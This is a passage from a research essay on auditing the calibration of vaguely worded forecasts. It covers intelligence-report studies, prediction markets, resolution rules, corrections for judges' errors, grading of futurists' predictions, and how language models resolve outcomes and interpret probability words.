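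Selection can also inflate the score of an author who avoids subjects they know little about. An audit of the forecasts that an AI advisor volunteers could therefore overrate it, because users can also ask about things it would not have brought up. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* found that key judgments were as accurate as the rest, which is mildly reassuring. But both kinds of judgment appeared in the Canadian reports, and nobody has scored the forecasts that the analysts left out.

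Warnings may also prevent what they predict, as Smith noted. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, saw no hint of this in ten of the fourteen documents, because events happened about as often as the wording implied. But events happened slightly less often than implied at six of the seven probability levels with enough data, and successful prevention would produce the same pattern. They proposed a better test, in which independent judges would sort forecasts by whether the forecasts had affected events, and the researchers would then compare calibration between the groups.

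### Hindsight among the readers

Readers who know what happened may interpret a forecast as firmer than its author intended. In their 2010 report, Lehner and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that political analysts misremembered even their own probabilities, by 10 to 15 points toward the outcome. Eleven of the fourteen documents in the 2012 study were several years old when the readers saw them. The readers gave their probabilities for the other three, all by Stratfor, in March 2011, near the start of the year the forecasts covered.

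| When readers gave their probabilities | Events | Average for events that happened, minus average for the rest | Absolute error | Distance from perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afterwards, all sources | 135 | 15 points | 0.37 | 12 points |
| Afterwards, Stratfor only | 59 | 15 points | 0.38 | 15 points |
| Early in the period, Stratfor | 52 | 37 points | 0.31 | 13 points |

Lehner and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that hindsight was a problem. It should have made the older documents look better, but if anything they look worse.

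The test is weaker than it seems, because the 37-point difference depends on a single document. Stratfor's 2011 forecast for Sudan supplied 14 of the 23 events that did not happen, and readers gave those 14 an average probability of 7.5%. In the other two documents, the averages were about 70% for events that happened and 72% for events that did not, so there was no discrimination. (These figures come from the paper's totals, because the printed averages for one of the documents do not match them.) Without the Sudan forecast, discrimination would have been better for the documents that readers saw after the events, as expected if hindsight influenced their estimates. That comparison includes only 36 events, too few to show a hindsight effect, but the study does not rule one out.

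Lehner and colleagues recommend including some readers who know nothing about the subject. Collecting the readers' probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes is safer still, and an auditor of an AI advisor can do this as the advisor gives its answers.

### American reports against a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, used imputed probabilities to compare 41 American intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Participants traded shares in possible events for points, and the price of a share served as a probability. Several hundred people traded regularly. Analysts from several agencies, who were among the leading experts on their subjects, wrote the reports together.

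Stastny and Lehner drew 99 questions from the reports, 71 with precise definitions and 28 in wording close to the original. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports acted as readers. For each question, a reader gave a personal probability, then read the report and imputed a probability from it. The reader then imputed a second probability in light of events since publication, and finally updated the personal one. Because the readers were busy, no question was answered by all five, and 16 were answered by only one.

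The imputed probabilities had an average absolute error of 0.416, compared with 0.302 for the market's probabilities on the days when the readers answered. The difference of 0.114 was similar for precise questions (0.107) and vague ones (0.127).

The market also had later news, since its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. If that news explained the market's lead, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank from 0.170 for delays of 10 to 35 days to 0.017 for delays of more than 50 days. Letting the readers take later events into account reduced the error of the imputed probabilities only slightly, to 0.394.

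Neither method was impressive. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so a forecaster who gave every event a probability of zero would have had an absolute error of 0.18. Absolute error favours extreme probabilities, but this forecaster's Brier score would also have roughly matched the market's. The readers interpreted the reports as predicting far more events than occurred. Of the 24 events with an imputed probability of around 70%, only a third happened. The calibration error was 0.097 for the reports and 0.047 for the market, compared with 0.018 in the 2012 study.

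Stastny and Lehner suspect that the questions were unusually hard, but the way they wrote them may also have contributed. Their fictional example of a typical passage includes a judgment, made "with moderate confidence", that a country will be more at risk of violence, and a statement that one group "might seek to confront" another's militia. The matching question is whether a clash will kill at least 100 people within a week. The passage gives no odds for that, so readers had to guess them from its general tone.

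The probabilities that readers imputed differed by at least 50 percentage points on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader. Stastny and Lehner regard wide disagreement as evidence that a report did not make a meaningful forecast. By that standard, the reports made no meaningful forecast on about a quarter of these questions.

### Whether the study scored the reports or the readers

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objected that the imputed probabilities largely reflected the readers' own opinions. The readers had just recorded those opinions on the same scale, and Mandel found it implausible that they could set them aside. He noted that even judges have trouble disregarding evidence they know to be inadmissible. In the study's data, the readers' first personal probabilities and their imputed probabilities correlated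 at 0.52. The readers who forecast best also produced the most accurate imputations. The two sets of Brier scores correlated at 0.98, although that figure comes from only five people.

Mandel also calculated Brier scores that the original paper had not reported:

| Source of the probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own opinions before reading | 0.194 |
| Imputed from the report | 0.252 |
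| Imputed from the report and later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own opinions after reading | 0.150 |

Individual readers were about as accurate as the market before reading the report. After reading it, they were more accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. This makes it hard to attribute the market's lead over the reports to the wisdom of crowds. The two groups also worked under different conditions, since people in the market choose their questions, update when they like and learn how accurate they were.

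Mandel thinks that imputing a probability from a whole report is so difficult that readers fall back on their own opinions and add noise. Even without bias, a random reading error with a standard deviation of 25 points adds 0.0625 to the expected Brier score, nearly as much as the 0.064 gap between the scores of the imputed probabilities and the market. Errors that large are plausible, since readers often disagree by 50 points. But averaging several readers' probabilities should have reduced such errors and narrowed the gap. Stastny and Lehner say that it made no substantive difference, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

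*A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (Lehner and Stastny, 2019) argues that two forecasts of the same events will correlate even if neither influences the other. Suppose someone guesses Toronto's average temperature for each month of the coming year, then copies the forecasts from a weather website. The guesses and the copies will correlate strongly because summer is warmer than winter, even though the guesses didn't bias the copying.

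To allow for bias from readers' own opinions, Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's imputed probabilities with that reader's opinions and with other readers' opinions. The average correlations were 0.43 and 0.26, respectively. The difference between their squares is about 0.12, so Lehner and Stastny estimate that bias accounts for very roughly 12% of the variance in the imputed probabilities. They consider this consistent with a test in their original paper, where a reader's opinion and imputation fell on the same side of the average imputation 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without bias.

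Lehner and Stastny's reply to the figure of 0.52 is good, but it probably underestimates the bias. They assume that bias cannot cause the correlation between different readers, but it can if the readers have similar opinions. If five readers all held the same opinions and wrote those down without opening the report, the two correlations would be equal and the method would find no bias. Bias may therefore account for well over 12% of the variance. Squaring Mandel's 0.52 gives a rough upper limit of 27%.

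Lehner and Stastny also dispute what the study was meant to measure. Mandel assumes that a report implies some correct probability, which readers may or may not recover. Lehner and Stastny reply that an author who writes "fair chance" may have meant nothing more exact. They scored the reports as readers understood them. On this view, reader bias would help explain why the reports did worse than the market, and would not invalidate the result. They concede that they had not shown the imputations to be reliable.

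The argument supports only the conclusion that the probabilities these readers inferred from the reports were less accurate than the market's. It does not show that the market forecasts better than the analysts who wrote the reports. It also leaves open how useful the reports were, because readers act on what they believe after reading, and those beliefs had the best Brier score of all. Little of that accuracy can be credited to the reports, since reading them made opinions more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could be due to chance.

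Stastny and Lehner did find one sign that readers learned something from the reports. In 37 cases, readers moved their opinions away from the probability they had imputed to the report, and 32 of those changes were improvements. Stastny and Lehner infer that the analysis in a report can be useful even when its forecast is wrong. But most of the events did not happen, so readers who lowered their probabilities for any reason would usually have been right.

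### Experiments that could settle it

Before any outcomes are known, researchers could test whether readers respond to the text or to their own opinions. They would give each reader, at random, one of two versions of a report that differ only in a probability word, such as whether a coup is "likely" or "unlikely". The two groups' numbers will differ greatly if readers follow the text, but not if they follow their own opinions. Readers should not state an opinion before imputing a probability, so a separate group who have not seen the report can supply the opinions. Researchers could also ask some readers again a few weeks later to measure how reliable their answers are.

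Auditors can check outside readers' probabilities against what the writers meant only if the writers recorded their own probabilities and left them out of the text. Analysts in the division that Mandel and Barnes studied did this. Outside readers could assign probabilities to the forecasts in the division's finished reports, and researchers could score those probabilities and the analysts' own against the same outcomes. The reports' wording isn't public, so someone inside the Canadian government would have to arrange the comparison.

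Mandel proposes comparing the market with analysts who work in the usual way, alone or in small teams, by giving both the same questions. Some analysts would answer in the seven official American probability words and others in numbers. Researchers could convert the words to numbers using the official midpoints, or values supplied by the analysts or by readers. If they also assigned people to each method at random, the market could not do better simply because it attracted people who like forecasting and are good at it.

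Experiments in which outside readers infer probabilities from prose forecasts are hard to run with intelligence analysts, who have little time and write secret reports. An AI advisor can answer the same question hundreds of times, in words and in numbers, and an auditor can change a word in its answer and show both versions to readers who have never thought about the subject. Lehner and Stastny suggest that analysts ask readers to infer probabilities from a draft, then tighten the wording before publication if the readers infer the wrong ones. An AI developer could do the same before releasing a model, perhaps using language models as some of the readers if they interpret the forecasts as people do.

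## Deciding whether a vaguely worded forecast came true

Scoring a forecast requires deciding whether the event happened, and vague wording can make this impossible even for someone who has all the facts. Forecasters check for this problem with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future, but not read the forecaster's mind, could answer it without asking what it means. For example, "Will the Bank of England's main interest rate be above 4% at noon in London on 31 March 2027?" passes. "Will the British economy struggle next year?" fails because even someone who knew every future statistic would have to ask which ones count.

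Everyday words can fail the test too. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket betting market on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Everyone could see the clothes, but traders disagreed about whether a suit needs a tie or matching jacket and trousers. The market had drawn over $200 million in trades, and the final ruling of "no" caused a backlash.

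Some questions can't be settled clearly because they don't name a source for the answer. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI betting on the exchange Kalshi, left out a market on the ranking of AI models because its rules did not specify a leaderboard, and plausible leaderboards can rank models differently on the same day.

### Rewriting a claim so that people can check it

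A question that Stastny and Lehner wrote shows how to repair a forecast that fails the test. It is based on an invented report, which warns that a country will be more at risk of "widespread internal violence" in the next year. The question is instead whether, before 1 January 2014, two named groups will have a "lethal confrontation" that kills at least 100 people within a week. The dead must belong to the groups' militias, with at least 10 on each side, and a major news source must confirm the clash.

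Two people reading the same newspapers should now nearly always give the same answer, but the question no longer matches the original claim. The report said that a risk would rise, which can be true even if no violence follows. Massacres of civilians would not count, nor would fighting that killed 60 militiamen a week for months, though most people would call either one widespread violence. A single battle in a remote valley would count, even though it is not widespread.

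Even this wording is ambiguous. The criteria require a confrontation "on or before" 1 January, but they also define "before" a date as up to the end of the previous day. A clairvoyant who foresaw a battle on 1 January could not tell whether it would count.

Rewriting a vague forecast as a precise event can also make the analyst look miscalibrated. Suppose an analyst sees a 60% chance of widespread violence, and half of all such outbreaks would include a battle that reaches the death count. If such battles happen only during widespread violence, the rewritten event has a 30% chance. A scorer who applies the analyst's 60% to that event will find a large error that came entirely from the rewriting. Stastny and Lehner avoided this by asking readers to infer a probability for the rewritten event from the original forecast.

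An auditor may be able to judge a vague forecast without rewording it. The study's 28 vague questions had no resolution criteria, but the market's administrators resolved all of them at their own discretion. The two questions they left unresolved were apparently precisely worded. But nobody tested whether other administrators would have given the same answers. An auditor could give judges the original and reworded versions of each forecast and check how often the answers differ.

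### Rules for awkward forecasts

When a forecast has no deadline, the scorer's choice of one can decide the result. An event with a 10% chance of happening in any given year has a 41% chance of happening within five years, so longer deadlines favour forecasts of change over forecasts that nothing will change. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* notes that large institutions almost never carry out a plan within three months of announcing it.

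An auditor can take the deadline from the context where possible, and otherwise use a default, such as one year, chosen before seeing any outcomes. Readers should know the deadline when they impute a probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead sets deadlines after the outcomes are known. It has a language model write questions from news articles that already contain the answers, and instructs the model to pick a date that lets the article settle the question. This is reasonable for making test questions, because the forecaster sees the deadline before answering. But an auditor who picked deadlines this way for existing forecasts would be fitting the deadlines to the outcomes.

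A conditional forecast should count only if its condition comes true. Otherwise the scorer should void it, because marking it correct would credit the advisor for a prediction that was never tested. If one condition in five comes true, auditors need to collect five conditional forecasts for every one they can score.

A conditional forecast needs resolution criteria for its condition as well as its outcome. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* includes a question on whether at least three states would pay to keep national parks open if a US government shutdown occurred between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A shutdown had begun on 1 October and lasted into November, so the scorer has to decide whether a shutdown that started before the period counts as occurring in it.

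Compound claims need splitting if the forecaster made each part separately. The American estimate on Iraq said that outside actors were not likely to be a major driver of violence or of the prospects for stability. Lehner and colleagues split this into two events, and the judges decided that outsiders had been a major driver of violence but not of stability, so the sentence produced one miss and one hit. Splitting would be wrong for a forecast that a bill will probably pass both chambers, because "probably" describes the combination. If each vote independently has an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that both succeed is only 64%.

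An advisor may tell ten thousand users that a recession is unlikely this year, but all of those statements are about the same event. The scorer should average the scores for all versions and count them as one event when working out how much evidence there is. A repeat with a different deadline is a new forecast, and the old one still counts. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. According to the software engineer Dan Luu, Ehrlich later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". An auditor who kept only the latest version would have no record that the original forecast failed.

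The scorer can restate a forecast that something will not happen as a forecast that it will, so an 80% chance of no strike becomes a 20% chance of a strike. Judges should see the positive version, because it is easy to make a mistake when answering "false" to a sentence that contains "not".

Confirming that an event didn't happen is harder than confirming that it did. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence that there wasn't one. For obscure events, a lack of reports is much weaker evidence. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* gives the example of whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain orders. AI agents got this wrong because they relied on a lack of search results. The scorer should decide in advance which register or publication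 would show the event, and then check that source.

### When the outcome stays unclear

Some outcomes remain unclear whatever the rules, though this is less common for questions written for forecasting. The platform Metaculus has historically voided about 8% of its questions, whereas the Canadian audit and Lehner and colleagues' study each had to drop about one in five forecasts.

Excluding vague forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes is fair to the forecaster, but it limits the audit to the clearest statements. Voiding them afterwards is riskier because failures may be easier to dispute than successes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 events an 80% chance each, and 80 of them happen. If judges void half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, 10 failures and 72 successes remain. The success rate rises to 88%, which makes the forecaster look underconfident.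 This effect may have contributed to the Canadian analysts' underconfidence, but it could explain all of it only if their failures were much easier to dispute than their successes.

Partial credit keeps the forecast in the audit, but entering a fraction as the outcome is too lenient, as it was in the Canadian audit. The scorer should instead average the two possible scores, weighted by how likely the judges think each outcome is. If a forecast gave an event 90%, and the judges think there is a 75% chance that it happened, the score is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21. This works when the facts are uncertain. If the facts are known and the event only partly happened, as when a ceasefire holds in all but one district, the judges need a threshold for counting it as having happened.

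Using more judges helps with both problems. Lehner and colleagues let judges answer "true", "false" or "don't know", or say which way they leaned, so a judge with a hunch did not have to claim certainty. Whichever method an auditor prefers, calculating the lowest and highest possible frequencies is worthwhile. If 62 of 100 events happened, 18 did not and 20 are void, the true frequency could be from 62% to 82%.

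### Correcting for judges' mistakes

Judges who give a clear answer can still be wrong. Suppose two judges are each right with probability $a$ and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A=a^2+(1-a)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Lehner and colleagues' judges agreed on 79% of the events for which both gave an answer. Putting 0.79 into the formula gives an accuracy of about 88% for each judge.

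Now suppose a fraction $t$ of the events really happened. The judges correctly accept most of these and wrongly accept a few of the rest, so the frequency they record is

$$q=at+(1-a)(1-t)$$

If 75% of the forecast events happened and judges are 90% accurate, they will on average mark 70% as having happened (0.675 + 0.025). This is too low because more events happened than didn't, so the judges have more chances to reject a true event than to accept a false one.

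Rearranging the formula shows why such mistakes resemble overconfidence:

$$q-\tfrac12=(2a-1)\left(t-\tfrac12\right)$$

Judges' errors pull every observed frequency towards 50%. If judges are right 90% of the time, events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 90% seem to happen 82% of the time, and events put at 10% seem to happen 18% of the time. This makes the forecasts look too extreme, as random errors by readers also do.

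To undo the effect, the scorer solves for $t$:

$$t=\frac{q-(1-a)}{2a-1}$$

In Lehner and colleagues' data, 80.4% of the events that readers put at about 90% appeared to have happened. If a single judge with 88% accuracy had decided them all, correcting for the judge's errors would raise that figure to about 90%, and the apparent overconfidence would vanish. The researchers' own correction raised it only to 84.2%, because two judges had agreed on many of the events, and two independent judges with 88% accuracy are right about 98% of the time when they agree.

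The correction assumes that all judges are equally accurate, and that they recognise events that happened as reliably as events that did not. If a judge misses some obscure events but never invents any, all the recorded frequencies will be too low, and the forecaster will seem to overestimate how often events happen. The formula can also give impossible answers. For example, if judges are assumed to be 90% accurate, it corrects a recorded frequency of 5% to minus 6%. This is probably because judges make fewer mistakes about events that plainly did not happen.

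The judges' independence matters most, because two judges who read the same mistaken article will agree and both be wrong. If each judge is right with probability $a$ and their errors have a correlation of $r$, they disagree at a rate of $2a(1-a)(1-r)$. With 79% agreement, each judge is right 88% of the time if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 70% of the time if the correlation is 0.5.

### Long-range predictions and the grader's rules

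Predictions made decades ahead rarely have clear deadlines or definitions, so their scores depend heavily on the grader. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Arb Research graded the nonfiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

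Karnofsky left ambiguous predictions out of the success rates. For predictions at least 30 years ahead, the table also shows the rates if all the ambiguous ones are counted as wrong or all as right.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Success rate, ambiguous left out | Counted as wrong | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
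| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Clarke scores higher than Asimov under two of these rules and lower under the third. The choice of rule matters more in small groups. Of Asimov's difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, 5 were right, 1 was wrong and 4 were ambiguous, so his success rate is 83% if the ambiguous ones are excluded and 50% if they count as wrong. Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record looked fine. Leech (2022) wrote in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

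Luu thinks this grading was too generous. He counts a near miss as a miss, and he would have left out two passages that Arb marked as right. One was a prediction that something "may well" happen, which Arb marked as unambiguously right although nothing could have proved it wrong. The other consisted of questions about how computers might affect professional sports.

Luu's own grading of futurists is much harsher. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. He counted 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two off. Luu graded a Wikipedia list of predictions that Kurzweil's business partner had cited to support the claim, and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. The 12 near misses account for only eight points of the 86%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from different standards for how well a technology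 must work before a prediction counts as correct. Kurzweil had predicted telephones that translate between languages by the early 2000s, and Luu marked this wrong because such translation was basically hopeless even in 2010.

Luu also shows how much the grading rules can change a score, even with the same grader. He gave a set of 2004 predictions by the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 when he read them literally, and between 7 and 8 when he gave credit for getting the direction right.

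How votes are combined can change the verdict. Volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of all the votes, 12% were "true", but when Luu averaged the votes for each prediction, only 3 out of 105 rounded to "true". He is right that pooling the votes is misleading, because volunteers chose which predictions to grade. But averaging pulls ratings away from the ends of the scale. If four people vote "true" and one votes "false", the average is "weakly true", while the median is "true". In *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reports an earlier round of volunteer grading, slightly more than 10% of the predictions were impossible to decide.

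None of these success rates measures calibration, because the predictions had no probabilities and Karnofsky did not ask Arb to infer any. He mentions a study that judged about 45% of the forecasts in the 1967 book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser took the book's authors to be 90–95% sure of their forecasts and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Readers who took the same forecasts as interesting possibilities would have no grounds for calling the authors overconfident.

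Strict grading is better for auditing calibration. A probability applies to a specific event, including its deadline. Accepting a prediction that comes true two years late replaces that event with one that has a later deadline and was therefore more likely to happen. Auditors can still allow some leeway if they set it in advance and tell the readers who assign probabilities to the forecasts. Scoring whether forecasts got the direction right helps people decide whose ideas to read, but that score should be separate.

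### Using language models to find and grade forecasts

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, which would be far too slow for auditing an AI advisor that makes thousands of forecasts a day. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to automate the work on one article by Asimov. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found between 6 and 17 predictions in different runs on the same text. A later model, o1, was more consistent, finding 12 to 17. In a typical run, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade as Arb. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the grades closer to Arb's, so agreement on a new article might be lower.

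*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) tests a model on a 2021 scenario that describes how AI might develop year by year. The grader marked its predictions for 2022 to 2024 by hand, rating 19 as totally correct, 9 as ambiguous or partly correct and 7 as totally incorrect. This is a good record for a text that its author did not intend as a list of firm predictions, but the grader spent only about an hour on the marking and relied mostly on intuition.

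The model, o3-mini, listed 29 predictions, compared with the 33 the grader found by hand. The grader accepted 23 of the 29, including two that the grader had missed. The model made mistakes that the rules for awkward forecasts are meant to prevent, merging separate claims about the size, cost and training time of AI systems into one and giving a 2030 deadline to a claim about Taiwan from the section on 2024. All three of the grader's examples of missed predictions were that something would not happen or would not work well, which suggests that an automated audit may overlook negative forecasts. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's grades differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75, but it had no web search. These models are old as of December 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

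Newer models with web search are much better at deciding outcomes, at least for carefully written questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved 1,499 questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 (8.7%) on which they disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 of the answers, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have voided.

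The system voided only 5 questions, while the expert's rate of 3 in 100 would imply about 45. The Gemini agents alone would have voided none, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. For one question about what a government web page had listed during a certain period, Gemini answered from the current page. Opus either recognised that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies of the page.

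A 2% rate of wrong answers would hardly affect calibration. Events that happen 90% of the time would seem to happen 88.4% of the time. But the researchers kept about one in nine of their 14,073 draft questions, after removing duplicates and any that their AI checkers did not rate as clear and certain to be resolvable. An auditor of prose forecasts cannot discard most of what the advisor says, and should expect more errors.

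Kota (*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, 2026) had less success with three cheaper models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi. The best single model gave the official answer 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this only to 83.4%. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because confidently wrong models led correct ones to change their answers. Accuracy was above 92% on sports and finance but below 67% on cryptocurrencies and companies.

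Voting helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes (the correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69). A formula that assumes independent judges would therefore greatly overstate the vote's accuracy. Still, when all three models gave the same answer with high confidence, as they did on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. This implies that the vote was right on only about 71% of the remaining questions, which Kota would send to human judges.

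Wen and colleagues tested models on harder cases, 259 Polymarket markets whose outcomes users had formally disputed. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final ruling in 89.6% of them. Holders of a digital token decide these rulings by vote, so a model that matches a ruling may still be wrong. Asking the same model more than once helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all three times in 96% of cases but matched the ruling in only 88%.

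The models were poor at predicting disputes from a market's rules. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from conflicting reports and changing facts, and that the clarity of the rules matters little. But the models may have been bad at detecting ambiguity, and Polymarket's rules are much more precise than ordinary prose.

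Shared mistakes are a particular danger when a language model judges an AI advisor's forecasts. If the same model, or one trained on similar data, both gives the advice and judges whether the forecasts came true, it may mark a false forecast as true for the same reason the advisor made it. This would make the advisor look better than it is, whereas independent errors usually make it look overconfident. To detect this, human judges need to check a random sample of all the outcomes, including those on which every model agrees.

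## Laboratory tests of how language models use probability words

Language models could also do an earlier step of an audit, reading each forecast and assigning it a probability, provided they read probability words roughly as people do. The AI advisor is usually a language model too, so an auditor also needs to know how models use these words when they write.

### Models as readers

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* gave 11 expressions to 19 models, ranging from small ones such as Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model rated each expression ten times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the prompts mentioned no event or speaker. The researchers compared the answers with the averages that Mosteller and Youtz had pooled from studies of people.

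The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly the same values. They rated the other words higher than people did. "Possible" had the largest gap, at about 51 for the models and 37 for people, and the models also disagreed with each other about it more than about any other word. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 85, while the models' add up to about 96. The researchers found only weak evidence that the gap is larger for negative words than for positive ones.

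Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but left them too high. It also led to some strange mistakes. In one trial, the model gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the question's text would occur in ordinary writing. An auditor who collected only the numbers would not have known why this one was so low.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some words but not others. The models' estimates also shifted when a prompt said "she" instead of "he", or was in Chinese instead of English. The shift between languages may be appropriate, because Chinese and English speakers may express uncertainty differently. In Stuff's *Probably doesn't mean the same thing to your AI* (2026), a member of that team gives the example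 of a model that uses "likely" for 80% when a reader takes it to mean 65%. The median answer for "likely" in Kucharski's quiz was 75%, so the gap depends on which people the model is compared with.

### From number to word and back

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* also tests whether models use and interpret probability words consistently. The researchers gave a model a number, such as 70, and asked it to describe the number in a word or short phrase. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers.

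Some error is unavoidable because words are coarser than numbers. A model that returns only $k$ evenly spaced numbers will be wrong by at least $25/k$ points on average, and one that always returns 50 will be wrong by about 25.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Unavoidable error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
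| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Mistral 7B did so badly that its answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Within a family, the larger models usually did better.

A model can have a small round-trip error and still use probability words differently from people. A model that described 30% as "likely" and then read "likely" as 30% would have no error. The paper warns that people will underestimate the probability a model is expressing when it writes "unlikely". Its evidence is that models read the word as a higher probability than people do, so the warning assumes that they also write it for higher probabilities. The round-trip test supports that assumption for the large models but not for the smallest ones.

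### When the reader already has an opinion

A model may have its own view of the subject of a real forecast. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, began with statements about which nobody could have a prior view. They showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. They put the same questions to ten models, using 14 expressions of uncertainty such as "likely".

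Seven of the models agreed with the human answers significantly better than the average person did. Gemini's average for an expression was typically about 4 points from the human average, while an individual person's was about 9 points away. Part of the reason is that the models' answers varied much less than people's. A good model can therefore stand in for a typical reader, but asking it repeatedly won't show how much readers would disagree.

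Belem and colleagues then used true and false statements from an easy general-knowledge quiz. The six best models rated the same expression 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was almost 50 points. People showed a much smaller difference. The researchers repeated the test with 400 statements based on school science questions and found gaps of about 6 to 17 points in nine of the ten models.

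The same thing can happen when a model summarises someone else's uncertainty. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies, each of which had found something "probable". ChatGPT turned this into something scientists "conclude" for the study on human activity and climate change, but into a "possible link" that a study "suggests" for the one on vaccines and autism. Many people would prefer those headlines, but a reader imputing probabilities has to report what the text conveys, even when the text is wrong.

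This error can make an advisor's forecasts look better than they were. Suppose an advisor calls 100 events "likely" and 75 of them happen. If a reader interprets every "likely" as 75%, the advisor gets a Brier score of 0.1875 and shows no discrimination. Now suppose the reader is a model that learned the outcomes in training, and this knowledge leads it to read "likely" seven points higher for the events that happened (78.5%) than for the others (71.5%). The Brier score improves to about 0.162, and the forecasts appear to separate the two kinds of event perfectly, although the advisor used the same word for all of them.

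Mandel raised a similar objection to the human readers in the American study. Researchers can prevent hindsight more easily with models, by choosing one whose training ended before the outcomes were known and denying it access to search, but the model can still have its own opinion about the event. The worst choice of reader may be the model that wrote the forecast. If it wrote "possible" about an event it considered very probable, it could read the word as a high probability and credit the text with information that no user received.

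Replacing the event with a neutral label might help, for example by changing "a strike at the port" to "event A" in the prompt. The experiment with Maria's boss suggests that models interpret probability words well in such cases. But people's interpretations depend on how common or serious the event is, and a model can't reproduce this if the prompt doesn't describe the event.

The models in these experiments are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at setting their opinions aside. But a later test suggests the underlying difficulty lasted at least into 2025. According to Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, researchers gave 24 advanced models 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact, and all of them had trouble with false beliefs that began "I believe that...". Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from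 knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that the models did not reliably acknowledge that the user held the belief.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* proposes another option, a small model that converts sentences into numbers. It probably contains too little knowledge about the world for that knowledge to influence many of its scores. On about 1,600 sentences that people had scored, this converter's typical error was about 7 points, while GPT-5's was between 13 and 17, depending on the instructions. But the researchers kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 human scores they collected. They dropped those too far from the usual range for the level of confidence a sentence was meant to express. This removed careless answers, and probably also many sincere ones from people who read the sentences differently, so real readers would disagree with the converter more often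 than the 7-point error suggests.

### Models as speakers

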